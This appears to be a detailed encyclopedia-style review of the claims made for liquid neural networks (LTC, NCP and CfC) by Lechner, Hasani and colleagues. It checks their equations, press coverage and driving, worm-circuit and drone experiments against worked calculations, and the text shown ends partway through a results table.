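# Reception and criticism of the liquid neural network claims co-authored by Mathias Lechner

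## What liquid neural networks are and what their authors claimed

Liquid neural networks are a family of small recurrent neural networks in which every neuron follows a differential equation and reacts faster or slower depending on its input. Mathias Lechner and Ramin Hasani, computer scientists trained at TU Wien in Vienna, developed them from 2018 on with Radu Grosu, Daniela Rus of MIT and others. The neuron model comes from computational neuroscience, and the wiring is partly modelled on that of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with very few nerve cells but surprisingly varied behaviour.

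Most of the claims go back to three papers. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, posted in June 2020 and published at the AAAI conference in 2021) defined the neuron that gives the liquid time-constant network (LTC) its name. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, October 2020) described a controller built from 19 such neurons that steered a car, a design called a neural circuit policy (NCP). *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 15 November 2022) introduced a faster successor to the LTC, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). Lechner is first author of the NCP paper, and the LTC and CfC papers list him and Hasani as equal contributors. All three papers predate the commercial models of Liquid AI, the company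 that grew out of this work.

### Recurrent networks and the rivals

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Its only memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, an ordinary recurrent network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input. A continuous-time network instead has a rule for the state's rate of change, so the state has a value at every moment, which is convenient when measurements arrive at uneven intervals.

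The usual baselines for liquid networks are two recurrent networks, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). The LSTM, from 1997, uses learned gates to control how much of its memory to keep, overwrite and pass on. The GRU is a simpler relative with fewer gates. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, use a mechanism called attention to relate all positions in a sequence to one another, instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step. State-space models do carry a hidden state, but update it linearly. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and standard recurrent networks, gives their standard form as x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du, where x is the hidden state, u the input, y the output and the capital letters are matrices. Because the update is linear, a computer can process a whole sequence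 in parallel.

### The LTC neuron

The older continuous-time recurrent network, which the liquid papers also use as a baseline, has the equation dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I). The first term makes the state leak away at a fixed rate, and the second adds whatever the inputs contribute. In the LTC paper Hasani and colleagues changed the second term to f(x, I)·(A − x), so that the input pulls the state towards a level A, more weakly the closer it already is. Multiplying out gives the LTC equation:

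dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)]·x + f(x, I)·A

Here x is the neuron's state, dx/dt is its rate of change over time t, and I is the input. The time constant τ is a positive number that sets how slowly the state fades without input. A is the level towards which the input pulls the state; in the biological interpretation, it corresponds to the voltage at which current through a synapse reverses. The strength of the pull is a positive number computed by f, a small neural network, from the input and the current state. Training sets τ, A and the weights inside f, which are fixed afterwards.

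The input strength f now appears inside the bracket that multiplies x, and this bracket governs speed. The neuron's effective time constant is therefore not τ but τ/(1 + τf), which moves whenever f moves. Hasani and colleagues proved limits for it. They assumed that f has the usual S-shaped form, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight W. Setting f to its top value gives the fastest response and setting it to zero the slowest:

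τ/(1 + τW) ≤ effective time constant ≤ τ

If τ = 1 and W = 4, a neuron's time constant is 1 with no stimulus and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 under the strongest stimulus. The neuron then reacts five times as fast, with no change to its trained parameters. The input also changes where the state settles. With A = 1, the state settles at 0.8 when f is held at 4. When f is held at 1, it settles at 0.5, with a time constant of 0.5.

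"Liquid" refers only to this variable time constant. Input-dependent timing is not unique to the LTC, because the forget gate of an LSTM also makes the rate of forgetting depend on the input. The differential equation adds provable limits on the network's behaviour. Besides the limits on speed, Hasani and colleagues showed that a neuron's state always stays within the range spanned by zero and its A values, however large the input grows. That guarantee is useful for a controller, but it ensures only that the output is bounded, not that it is correct.

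The price is computation. Nobody had a formula for the state at a later time, so the LTC needs a numerical solver, software that approximates the solution in small steps. The team wrote its own, with the update

x(t + Δt) = [x(t) + Δt·f·A] / [1 + Δt·(1/τ + f)]

and repeated it several times for each input. The example neuron shows why one step is not enough. Start it at x = 0 with f held at 4. After 0.1 time units the true state is 0.31. A single step of 0.1 yields 0.27, and two steps of 0.05 yield 0.29. More steps bring more accuracy and take more time. In the ncps documentation, the manual for their own software, the developers concede that the solver "seriously slows down" both training and use.

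### The closed-form successor

The CfC removes the solver. Hasani and colleagues began with the simplest case, one neuron with one input and no connection back to itself, and derived an approximate formula for its state:

x(t) ≈ (x₀ − A)·exp(−[1/τ + f(I)]·t)·f(−I) + A

where x₀ is the state at the start. To get there they added a constant to the LTC equation to make it symmetrical. They acknowledged that this "may appear to profoundly alter the dynamics" and answered that in numerical experiments the effect was marginal. On paper the alteration is not small. The altered neuron always comes to rest at A, so in the example above it would settle at 1 under either stimulus, where the original settles at 0.8 or 0.5. The practical check was more reassuring. The team put the trained parameters of the 19-neuron driving network into the formula, compared the output with that of the solver on recorded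 drives, and found a mean squared error of 0.006.

The formula trained badly, because the exponential dies away so fast that the learning signal vanishes with it. So the team replaced the exponential with a smoother S-shaped function σ, and put learned networks in place of the constants. The result is the CfC update:

x(t) = σ(−f(x, I)·t)·g(x, I) + [1 − σ(−f(x, I)·t)]·h(x, I)

In this formula f, g and h are three small networks that share their first layers. The networks g and h each compute a candidate value for the new state. The σ term is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to g, with the rest going to h. The gate's inputs include t, the time elapsed. If f equals 2, the weight given to g is 50 per cent at t = 0, 12 per cent at t = 1 and a quarter of one per cent at t = 3. Data recorded at irregular intervals need no special treatment because t is just another input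 to the gate, as *MTLiquid* (2026), a paper on health monitoring, explains.

So a CfC is a new network whose shape was suggested by an approximate solution to a simplified version of the LTC equation, not a solution to the LTC equation itself. The error of 0.006 applies to the formula before the team rebuilt it. According to the review *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), Cantini and colleagues have since worked out an exact closed form for the LTC, which a recursive algorithm evaluates to any desired precision. In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023), members of the original group used a CfC with no t in it, and wrote that f is then no longer a time constant but "an adaptive gating mechanism". Without t, the CfC looks a lot like a GRU, except that its gate mixes two new proposals instead of mixing the old state with one new proposal.

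### The 2020 driving network

The network that made the work famous has two parts. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, condenses each frame from the car's camera into 32 numbers, called features. An NCP of 19 LTC neurons and 253 synapses then turns these into a steering command. The NCP has four layers, modelled on the worm's wiring. Sensory neurons receive the features, interneurons and command neurons process them, and motor neurons produce the output. Most possible connections are missing. Yuan (2020), writing for the news site Synced, reported that the control part was 970 times sparser than that of the LSTM the team compared it with, and that the full network was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network used for comparison.

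The figure of 19 neurons covers only the control part. In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), the press release for the paper, Lechner said the whole system had 75,000 trainable parameters. Even at four or five parameters each, the control part's 253 synapses account for little more than a thousand of these, so nearly all the rest must be in the convolutional part. Alexander Amini, a co-author, said in MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* that the convolutional part "has nothing to do with the actual steering of the vehicle". It does not produce the steering commands, but the team trained both parts together on the steering commands of human drivers, so steering errors also shaped its 32 features.

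The release describes training data from many hours of human driving around Boston. But the team ran the real-car tests on a private track with narrower roads and no lane markers, and they report in the ncps repository that no model trained on public roads generalized well to it. They therefore recorded a human driver on the track and trained every model for the car tests, including the NCP, on those recordings alone.

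### The claims in the authors' words

The first claim was about interpretability. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), with Lechner as first author, advertised "interpretable dynamics at the cell level" for small controllers built on a reflex circuit of the worm. The 2020 paper by Lechner and colleagues claimed "superior generalizability, interpretability and robustness" compared with black-box systems orders of magnitude larger. Hasani made the boldest claim in IST Austria's release, saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified" and that larger deep learning models could not reach this degree of interpretability. In practice, the team recorded each neuron's activity and time constant during a drive and plotted them along the road and against the steering angle. The claim concerns the 19 control neurons. Knowing the role of each would not explain what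 the 32 features stand for, and those features come from conventional convolutional layers.

The robustness claim covers both noise and new surroundings. In the same release, Lechner said that when the team disturbed the camera images, the noise became "an insurmountable problem" for other deep networks, while the NCPs resisted it well. He called this resistance "a direct consequence of the novel neural model and the architecture", a causal claim that needs more support than a good driving result. For new surroundings, the 2020 paper claimed "superior generalizability". The CfC announcement, MIT EECS's *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*, went further, citing "early evidence" that CfCs learn a task from images in one environment and apply the skill in an entirely new one without more training. In the CfC paper, Hasani and colleagues made the narrower claim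 that CfCs have robustness properties similar to those of LTC-based networks, based on a lane-keeping experiment with added noise.

Efficiency means size in the NCP paper and speed in the CfC paper. Lechner said that the NCP controllers were up to three orders of magnitude smaller than the previous state of the art would have allowed. Hasani and colleagues reported that CfC models were "between one and five orders of magnitude faster" in training and use than counterparts based on differential equations. Those counterparts all depend on numerical solvers, which LSTMs and GRUs do not use, so the figure does not show how fast a CfC is compared with an LSTM or a GRU.

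In the LTC paper, Hasani and colleagues claimed that LTCs could represent more complex behaviour than other continuous-time networks, "at the expense of elevated time and memory complexity", and that they predicted time series better. They reported gains of 5 to 70 per cent in four of seven experiments and comparable results in the other three. Their own table shows more mixed results, with the LSTM averaging better than the LTC on three of the seven tasks. The LTC's squared error on traffic volume was much lower than the LSTM's (0.099 against 0.169), but its lead over the older continuous-time network on room occupancy (94.63 against 94.54 per cent accuracy) was well within the spread over five runs.

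The papers also contain limits that were rarely repeated with the claims. Lechner and his co-authors wrote that LTCs "would not be the obvious choice for learning long-term dependencies". In the CfC paper they recommended CfCs for limited or irregular data, for devices that need efficiency and for uses where interpretability matters. For language modelling, with plenty of data and computing power, they called transformers and their variants "great choices".

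## Press coverage and expert comment, checked against the models

Most people learned about liquid networks from university press releases and a few magazine articles. The best-known article is Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning*, a friendly profile of Hasani and Lechner from February 2023. Hasani recalled in *Intelligence on the Edge*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that venture capitalists filled his inbox after the profile came out.

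### What the outside experts praised

Quanta Magazine quoted three academics from outside the team, all favourable. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called liquid networks "an elegant and compact alternative". He added, in a carefully limited comparison, that experiments already showed them running faster and more accurately than other continuous-time networks.

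Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, Urbana-Champaign, was less careful when he said the CfC method was "beating the competition by several orders of magnitude without sacrificing accuracy". In the CfC paper, Hasani and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on a task that involves recognizing people's activities from their phones' motion sensors. The CfC took 0.084 minutes and the most accurate solver-based rival took 8.49, a factor of about 100, at nearly the same accuracy (84.9 against 84.6 per cent). But a GRU adapted to irregular data took 0.15 minutes, so the CfC was less than twice as fast. It was also about four percentage points more accurate than the GRU, which is a good result. Mitra's remark holds for networks that need a numerical solver, which most engineers were not using.

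Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, Boulder, praised the networks' stability, which he described as "baked into these systems by their sheer structure". The mathematics supports this, since an LTC neuron's state cannot leave a fixed range, and a CfC's new state is a weighted average of two candidate values, so it stays bounded as long as they do. He also thought the networks sat in a "sweet spot" where behaviour is interesting without becoming chaotic. That is a judgement and does not follow from the bounds, because chaotic systems such as the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of the weather, can also stay within a fixed range forever.

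A fourth endorsement came from industry. In the CfC announcement by MIT EECS, Sildomar Monteiro, who led the AI group at Aurora Flight Sciences, described a significant gain in computational efficiency "for this class of neural networks". His wording was more exact than Mitra's. Monteiro had no part in the paper, but Aurora is a Boeing company. MIT News' *“Liquid” machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* reported that Boeing had helped fund the LTC research, and Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that Boeing hosted his postdoctoral work at MIT. None of the four endorsers described building or testing their own liquid network.

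Quanta Magazine's profile also mistakenly described the signalling between liquid neurons as "a probabilistic process", and Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, wrote similarly of "nonlinear probabilities". The LTC equation has no random term, so the same starting state and input always give the same output. The confusion may come from the CfC paper, where Hasani and colleagues list features of real synapses, including the probability that receptors activate. Their model replaces all of these features with the ordinary function f.

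Quanta Magazine also traced the name "liquid" to the nonlinear response of the synapses, but an LSTM responds nonlinearly too, and the name refers to the variable time constant. Rus told the magazine that the driving model "can sample more frequently, for instance when the road is twisty". However, the camera's frame rate determines how often images arrive, and the LTC equation doesn't affect it. A neuron can only react faster or slower to the images it receives.

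### The doubters

Little informed criticism was published in these years. Most of the public doubts came from people who claimed no expertise. The person who started one online forum thread said they knew little about machine learning and wondered whether such large gains in performance, interpretability and generalization at once were too good to be true. Someone who gave no credentials replied that the results looked real and promising for self-driving cars, but that it was unclear how to use the networks for language. The main novelty of liquid networks is continuous time, whereas text comes in separate words or word pieces.

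The point about language is good but slightly overstated. A CfC can process text, and Hasani and colleagues tested CfCs on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When timing carries no information, they feed in evenly spaced values of t between two preset limits. The network then works much like any other gated recurrent network, and its special treatment of elapsed time doesn't help. CfCs are better suited to speech and other audio.

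In the blog post *liquid*, a self-described outsider was "struggling to understand" whether liquid networks were the real deal. The blogger found Quanta Magazine's profile "mushy" and hype-like, but granted that the worm does a lot with 302 neurons. The post is a useful record of how the coverage struck a sceptical scientific reader, but it contains almost no technical argument. In its one technical remark, the blogger gives the team "bonus points" for solving its equations with Euler's method, the simplest available. The team's solver is somewhat better than Euler's method because it puts the leak in the denominator, which keeps the state bounded even when the steps are large.

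So neither the praise nor the doubt settles much, and it is more productive to check the headline claims against the equations.

### Learning "on the job"

In 2021 MIT News announced a network that "learns on the job, not just during its training phase". TechCrunch repeated the phrase, as did MIT EECS in 2022. Most readers would take this to mean that the network keeps improving with experience.

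Hasani told Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, that liquid networks are "not continual learning systems". He described a continual learning system as one that keeps receiving new data and retunes its own parameters. In a liquid network, he said, the parameters are fixed after training, as in any other neural network, and only the dynamics respond to the input.

In 2021, MIT News wrote that Hasani "allowed the parameters to change over time". This wording blurs the distinction between the network's parameters and its effective time constant. The time constant changes with the input, but the parameters do not.

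If a single neuron has τ = 1 and no connection back to itself, its state fades as exp(−t) after a strong stimulus ends. Less than one per cent is left after 5 time units, so the neuron responds to the next stimulus almost exactly as it did to the first. Loops between neurons can hold information for longer, as in every recurrent network, but the weights do not change after training.

A network with fixed weights can store recent experience in its hidden state and act on it, and some researchers call this learning. The sentence in the release is true in that sense, but it is also true of LSTMs and transformers. Large language models, for example, do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. MIT News presented the ability as a contrast with ordinary networks, whose behaviour it called fixed after training. That contrast would hold only if liquid networks kept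 changing their weights after training, which they do not.

Hasani's explanation of his favourite example has changed in the same direction. In 2021 he said that the network's fluidity made it more resilient when heavy rain obscured a car's camera. In 2026 he used the rain example again, but explained that the neurons apply a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid flicker. This mechanism is plausible, but a neuron with a fixed time constant also has it, so the example doesn't show how much the liquid part adds.

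### Nineteen neurons

Hackaday reported that the lane-keeping system performed well with "only 19 neurons" and suggested that liquid networks might break the rule that larger models are more accurate. Quanta Magazine reported 19 neurons and 253 synapses. Neither mentioned the convolutional network that processes the camera images first. MIT EECS did mention it, describing the system as "19 neurons plus a small perception module", but "small" needs context because that module holds nearly all of the system's 75,000 parameters.

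A second problem is the unit, because researchers normally state the size of a network in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked Hasani why his team counted neurons instead. Hasani replied that each liquid neuron is a whole equation with internal feedback and computes more than an ordinary one, which made it a natural unit for the research. His rule of thumb for converting neurons to parameters in the early networks was to "multiply by seven".

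For the driving network this gives 19 × 7 = 133 parameters, which is too low because the network has 253 synapses and each needs at least one parameter. The procedure that Hasani and colleagues give for converting an LTC network into closed form lists three parameters per synapse (two for the position and steepness of its S-shaped response, one for its level A) and a time constant for each neuron. The control part therefore has 3 × 253 + 19 = 778 parameters, nearly six times as many as the rule gives, and a separate strength for each synapse would bring the total above 1,000. No fixed multiplier can work in general, since the number of synapses depends on the wiring. Hasani made the remark offhand in an interview and may have been thinking of the parameters inside a single connection.

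Even after the correction, the sparse wiring still saves parameters. A standard LSTM with 19 units reading the same 32 features would need 4 × (19 × 32 + 19 × 19 + 19) = 3,952 parameters, about five times as many as 778. Counting neurons arguably hides this saving, but it also makes the whole system sound smaller than it is. "A car steered by a network of 75,000 parameters" would still have been a respectable headline in 2020, when networks for the same job were often far larger.

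A network with few neurons can still require a lot of computation. MIT News wrote that the liquid network's small size let it complete its tests "without a steep computing cost". The team had acknowledged elevated time and memory complexity in the paper that MIT News was covering, and Lechner later told Quanta Magazine that the first driving model was "really slow".

Hasani has since switched to the usual unit, parameters. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when Liquid AI advertises a model with a billion parameters, it means a billion in the same sense as everyone else. He also said that liquid networks involve no magic and no free lunch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a broken scaling law.

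### The "solved" equation

The most dramatic headline, *MIT solved a century-old differential equation to break 'liquid' AI's computational bottleneck*, was about the CfC paper. The "century-old" comes from MIT EECS, which dated the neuron equation to 1907 in its announcement and said there had been no known solution since. In the same announcement, Rus correctly referred to a "closed form approximation". Quanta Magazine also called the solution approximate, but confusingly wrote "almost exact, or 'closed-form'", as if the two meant the same. A closed form is an answer written as an ordinary formula, and it can be exact or approximate.

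It is unclear which equation had gone unsolved since 1907. Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that it was the membrane equation of the French physiologist Louis Lapicque, and that his team was the first to solve this type of equation. But Lapicque's model, in its usual modern form, is a simple leak plus an input current, and standard calculus gives the solution for a constant current. The CfC formula does not solve the later Hodgkin–Huxley equations for nerve impulses either, which are much harder. In the paper, Hasani and colleagues made the narrower claim that they had approximated an integral in the LTC equation that had no known closed form. The integral has no closed form because it contains an input that can be any signal.

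For the single neuron without feedback that their theorem covers, the LTC equation has an exact and quite elementary solution whenever the input stays constant for a while, as it does between two camera frames:

x(t) = r + (x₀ − r)·exp(−[1/τ + f]·t), where r = f·A / (1/τ + f)

Here x₀ is the starting state and r is the resting value that the neuron approaches. This makes it easy to test the approximation. Let 1/τ = 1, f = 0.5 and A = 1, and start the neuron at zero. The true resting value is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The formula in the theorem, (x₀ − A)·exp(−[1/τ + f]·t)·f(−I) + A, has only one term that depends on time, and that term vanishes, so the formula approaches A = 1. This is three times the true value. For the standard S-shaped f, a value of 0.5 means that the input I is zero, so f(−I) is 0.5 as well, and the complete comparison looks like this:

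| Time | LTC equation, exact | Altered equation, exact | Formula in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

As the middle column shows, most of the gap comes from the constant that the team added for symmetry, which changes the last term of the equation from A·f to A·(1/τ + f). In general, this causes an error of A·(1/τ)/(1/τ + f) in the resting value, which is small when the input is strong compared with the leak and large when it is weak. The factor f(−I) adds a separate error at the start, where the formula gives 0.5 instead of the neuron's actual value of 0.

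In *Liquid Gated Attention*, Jiang, Xu and Yang (2026) call the change a "structural symmetry assumption". They adopt it for their own model but state that the result does not exactly reproduce the original LTC dynamics. The original team also became more open about the change. In the June 2021 preprint, Hasani and colleagues introduced the extra constant without defending it, as a step that let them apply the theory of linear equations. That theory also works for the unaltered equation, and the constant only shortens the solution. In the 2022 journal version, they acknowledge this and add the appeal to numerical experiments.

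The theorem has a proven error bound, |x₀ − A|·exp(−t/τ), which shrinks to zero over time, and the paper calls the approximation "tightly bounded". But the bound measures the distance to the altered equation's solution, not to the LTC's state. In the example, it allows an error of 0.37 at time 1, when the actual distance from the LTC's state is 0.63 and still growing. The proof shows that the bound is tight in the sense that the error gets arbitrarily close to it for some inputs, which does not mean that the approximation fits well. The bound is loose enough that answering A at every moment, whatever the input, would also satisfy it, because the state in the altered equation differs from A by |x₀ − A|·exp(−t/τ) times a factor that never exceeds 1.

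In the experiment with the trained driving network, the mean squared error was 0.006, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.08. Whether that is small depends on the range over which the output varied. The fit is better than the worked example would suggest, perhaps because the trained neurons had slow leaks or strong inputs, which reduce the approximation's error. But the experiment covered one network on one task and replayed recorded drives, so the approximation never steered a car and its errors could not affect its later inputs.

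Outside researchers have quietly noted the problem. The comparison *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* lists "approximation error" among the drawbacks of the CfC. Clotilde Cantini, Emilie Rolland-Piegue and Daniel Schmitter went further and published an exact closed form in *IEEE Signal Processing Letters* in 2025. They probably have the best claim to a headline about solving the liquid equation exactly. It is less clear how their version would perform in practice, and the benchmark in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* includes the LTC and the CfC but not their version.

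The error matters little for the CfC as engineers use it. The final model replaces A and the other constants with trained networks, so training can put the resting value wherever the data require. As a result, though, the CfC can no longer be assumed to share the LTC's properties. MIT EECS wrote that the new models have the same characteristics as the old ones, "flexible, causal, robust, and explainable", but the mathematics does not guarantee that.

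Hasani told Quanta Magazine that the new networks could simulate brain activity at a scale that had been out of reach, and Mitra found the prospect "kind of poetic". Brain simulation is the harder case because a simulation is supposed to reproduce how a given neuron behaves, so training cannot remove the error without changing the neuron. Researchers would first need to correct a formula that triples the resting value under a weak input, or replace it with an exact one.

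## Experiments on interpretability and robustness

The claims that liquid networks are interpretable and robust depend on experiments, because the equations neither prove nor disprove them. Lechner, Hasani and their colleagues ran most of the prominent experiments themselves.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretability" for at least three properties. A network can have few enough parts for a person to inspect them all. Its parts can have roles that a person can name, such as a neuron that is active in left turns. Or someone can have an explanation that predicts what the network will do, including in new situations or after a change to one of its neurons.

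A network can have one of these properties without another. A loop of a few neurons can behave in ways that nobody foresees, and a neuron can be active during left turns without helping to cause them. For a self-driving car, the most important property is that people can predict what the network will do.

Hasani defined interpretability more broadly in his dissertation, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020). He called one model more interpretable than another if people find its internal dynamics, decisions and predictions easier to understand, and added that interpretability should also establish causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. Under this definition, a network that drives well despite noise counts as partly interpretable, even if nobody understands how it does so.

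### What the driving study showed about its neurons

As part of the evidence in the 2020 driving study, Lechner and colleagues mapped which parts of an image the network responds to. They used VisualBackProp, a method that other engineers had developed for ordinary convolutional driving networks. It averages the responses within each convolutional layer, then works back from the last layer to the first, enlarging each averaged map and multiplying it by the map from the layer before. Bright areas in the result show where all the layers responded strongly.

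In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that the networks focused on "the curbside and the horizon" and called this behaviour "unique among artificial intelligence systems". These are sensible places to look, but the method used to map the networks' focus uses only the convolutional layers, so the map doesn't show what the 19 control neurons do with the features they receive. Those neurons affect the map only indirectly, because the team trained them together with the convolutional layers. A better map is therefore evidence of better perception, but it isn't evidence that the control neurons are easier to interpret.

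The evidence about single cells consists of the team's activity plots. One set compares 13 NCP cells with 64 LSTM cells. An LSTM with 13 cells would have been a fairer control, because 13 plots are easier to read than 64.

The study therefore established that the control part of the network has few components, and its plots support the idea that some of them have identifiable roles. It did not test whether those roles predict the network's behavior. An obvious test would have been to switch off a neuron and check whether the steering changed as its supposed role implied. Hasani knew the technique, as his dissertation includes an analysis that removes cells from trained LSTMs and measures the effect on accuracy. That analysis also shows that researchers can study LSTMs cell by cell.

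### The worm circuit and its controls

An earlier study by Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), had better controls. They used the circuit that makes the worm move away when someone taps its dish. They kept its wiring of 11 neurons and 28 synapses and trained only the parameters, by making small random changes and keeping those that improved the score. The tasks included balancing a pendulum, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a simulated robot called HalfCheetah run.

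The team compared the circuit with an LSTM and an ordinary feedforward network with the same number of cells. They also built randomly wired circuits with the same number of neurons and synapses. The table gives average scores, with success rates in brackets.

| Network | Pendulum | Hill car | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 1,169 (90%) | 91.5 (80%) | 2,587 (73%) |
| Random wiring | 138 (10%) | 54.0 (50%) | 1,743 (50%) |
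| LSTM | 629 (40%) | 97.5 (100%) | 1,589 (10%) |
| Feedforward network | 1,177 (100%) | 95.9 (100%) | 1,272 (0%) |

The worm circuit beat random wiring on all three tasks, which is evidence that this particular wiring helps. It clearly beat conventional networks only on HalfCheetah, where the randomly wired circuits also scored higher than the LSTM and the feedforward network. Some of the advantage must therefore come from something other than the worm's wiring, perhaps the neuron model or the training method.

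The worm circuit's pendulum score in the table, 1,169 ± 22, also needs a caveat, because such a small spread is hard to reconcile with a 90 per cent success rate unless Hasani and colleagues left out the failed runs. In their separate comparison with random wiring, they give the circuit 866 ± 418 and explain that the large spread comes from including failures. The score for random wiring is the same in both comparisons and includes failures. With 866, the worm circuit still scores far higher than random wiring but well below the feedforward network.

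The same study includes an early attempt to identify the roles of individual neurons. The team used the circuit to park a small wheeled robot and found that the neuron AVA was highly active in right turns and the neuron AVB in left turns. But the researchers had themselves connected AVA to the right-turn output and AVB to the left-turn output, so the design had already partly assigned these roles.

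They also proposed a rule for classifying neurons by how often a neuron's activity changes in the same direction as a motor neuron's. A neuron contributes positively if it has more than half as many same-direction changes as opposite-direction changes, negatively if it has more than half as many opposite-direction changes as same-direction changes, and otherwise switches between the two. As printed, this rule can't work. A neuron with 40 same-direction changes and 60 opposite-direction changes would count as both positive and negative, and no mixture of changes produces the "switching" label that the team gave to two neurons. The team presumably used a different threshold from the one it printed.

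### Measuring whether a neuron has one job

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, measured interpretability numerically instead of judging it by inspecting plots. Hasani and Rus are among the co-authors, so the test is not independent, but it compares six architectures with similar numbers of cells.

For each neuron, the team trained a decision tree, a flow chart of threshold questions, to predict the neuron's activity from facts such as the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre. Each route through the tree stands for a strategy, for example how to steer when the car is to the right of the centre. The main measure, the mutual information gap, asks how much more the best-matched neuron reveals about a strategy than the runner-up does. Leaving out a correction for overlapping strategies,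 it is

gap = (information from best neuron − information from runner-up) / total uncertainty about the strategy

averaged over all strategies. If the uncertainty is 1 bit, the best neuron supplies 0.6 bits and the runner-up 0.2, the gap is 0.4. Higher is better. The team also counted the routes per neuron, where fewer means a shorter explanation.

| Network | Gap, HalfCheetah | Gap, driving | Routes, HalfCheetah | Routes, driving |
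|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.182 | 0.135 | 5.66 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.183 | 0.161 | 5.78 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 0.195 | 5.62 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 0.159 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.160 | 0.139 | 5.94 | 5.50 |
| NCP | 0.216 | 0.390 | 3.94 | 4.12 |

(An ODE-RNN is a recurrent network whose state follows a learned differential equation between inputs.)

The NCP has the largest gap in both simulated driving and HalfCheetah, and Wang and colleagues also rank it first on a pendulum task. In driving, its gap is twice that of the LSTM, but they report no spread. On HalfCheetah, its lead over the ODE-RNN is smaller than the spread over five runs. The GRU has slightly shorter explanations than the NCP in driving.

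Surprisingly, the CfC came last in driving on five of the six measures the team reported, and second to last on the gap. This contradicts MIT EECS's description of CfCs as explainable in the same way as the older models. It also casts doubt on whether liquid neurons themselves explain the NCP's good scores. The layered wiring may matter more, or the choice of neurons to examine, since the team looked only at the command neurons of the NCP but at the whole recurrent state of the LSTM, GRU, ODE-RNN and CfC.

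This study comes closer to testing prediction than the 2020 one. One NCP neuron in the HalfCheetah task was most active when the robot was about to trip, and the team proposed watching such neurons to detect failures. But the comparison scores only measure how neatly neuron activity matches strategies, so they don't show how well anyone could foresee a fall. The team also didn't test the explanations on people. They relied on earlier research that linked shorter explanations to faster and more satisfied readers, and showed that networks with larger gaps tend to have shorter explanations (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.77). Both quantities come from the same decision trees, which probably accounts for some of the correlation.

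### Driving in noise

To test robustness, Lechner and colleagues added random noise to the camera images while the car was driving. They compared the NCP with a convolutional network, an LSTM and the older continuous-time recurrent network, at noise variances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.3 is a severe test, because the standard deviation is 0.55, more than half the range from black to white.

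The four networks had comparable errors on recorded drives, as Synced reported, and the LSTM had the best result. But the LSTM failed to drive properly in the car test with noise. The results differed because a human driver controlled the car in the recordings, so a network's output had no effect on the images that followed. In a closed-loop test, a small steering error moves the car and changes the next image, which can lead to a bigger error. The study's most useful finding is arguably that a low error on recorded data can be a poor guide to how well a network drives.

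The test is weaker evidence for Lechner's claim that the resistance to noise follows directly from the neuron model and architecture. The NCP and the LSTM differed in neuron model, wiring and size, so the test can't show which difference helped. The team also chose the training settings by performance on recorded data and, because of the computation required, did not search them exhaustively. An LSTM tuned for closed-loop driving might have done better.

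Even the difference in size is uncertain. The NCP was reported to be 970 times sparser than the LSTM and, according to Synced, 241 times sparser than the older continuous-time network. An LSTM with 64 cells and 32 inputs has 4 × 64 × (32 + 64) = 24,576 weights, 97 times the NCP's 253 synapses. A continuous-time network of the same width has 6,144, or 24 times as many. Both ratios are about a tenth of the published ones, which suggests a misplaced decimal point, unless the baselines received far more features than the NCP. The team released the recordings of the test drives, so outsiders can check the driving results.

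### Drones in unfamiliar places

The strongest evidence for robustness is a drone study in *Science Robotics*, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained networks to imitate a human pilot flying towards targets in a wood, then tested whether they could fly a drone to a red camping chair about 10 metres away. The test sites were the same wood, a neighbouring part of it, a campus lawn, and a brick patio with other chairs as distractions. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the camera image for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights at each site.

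| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

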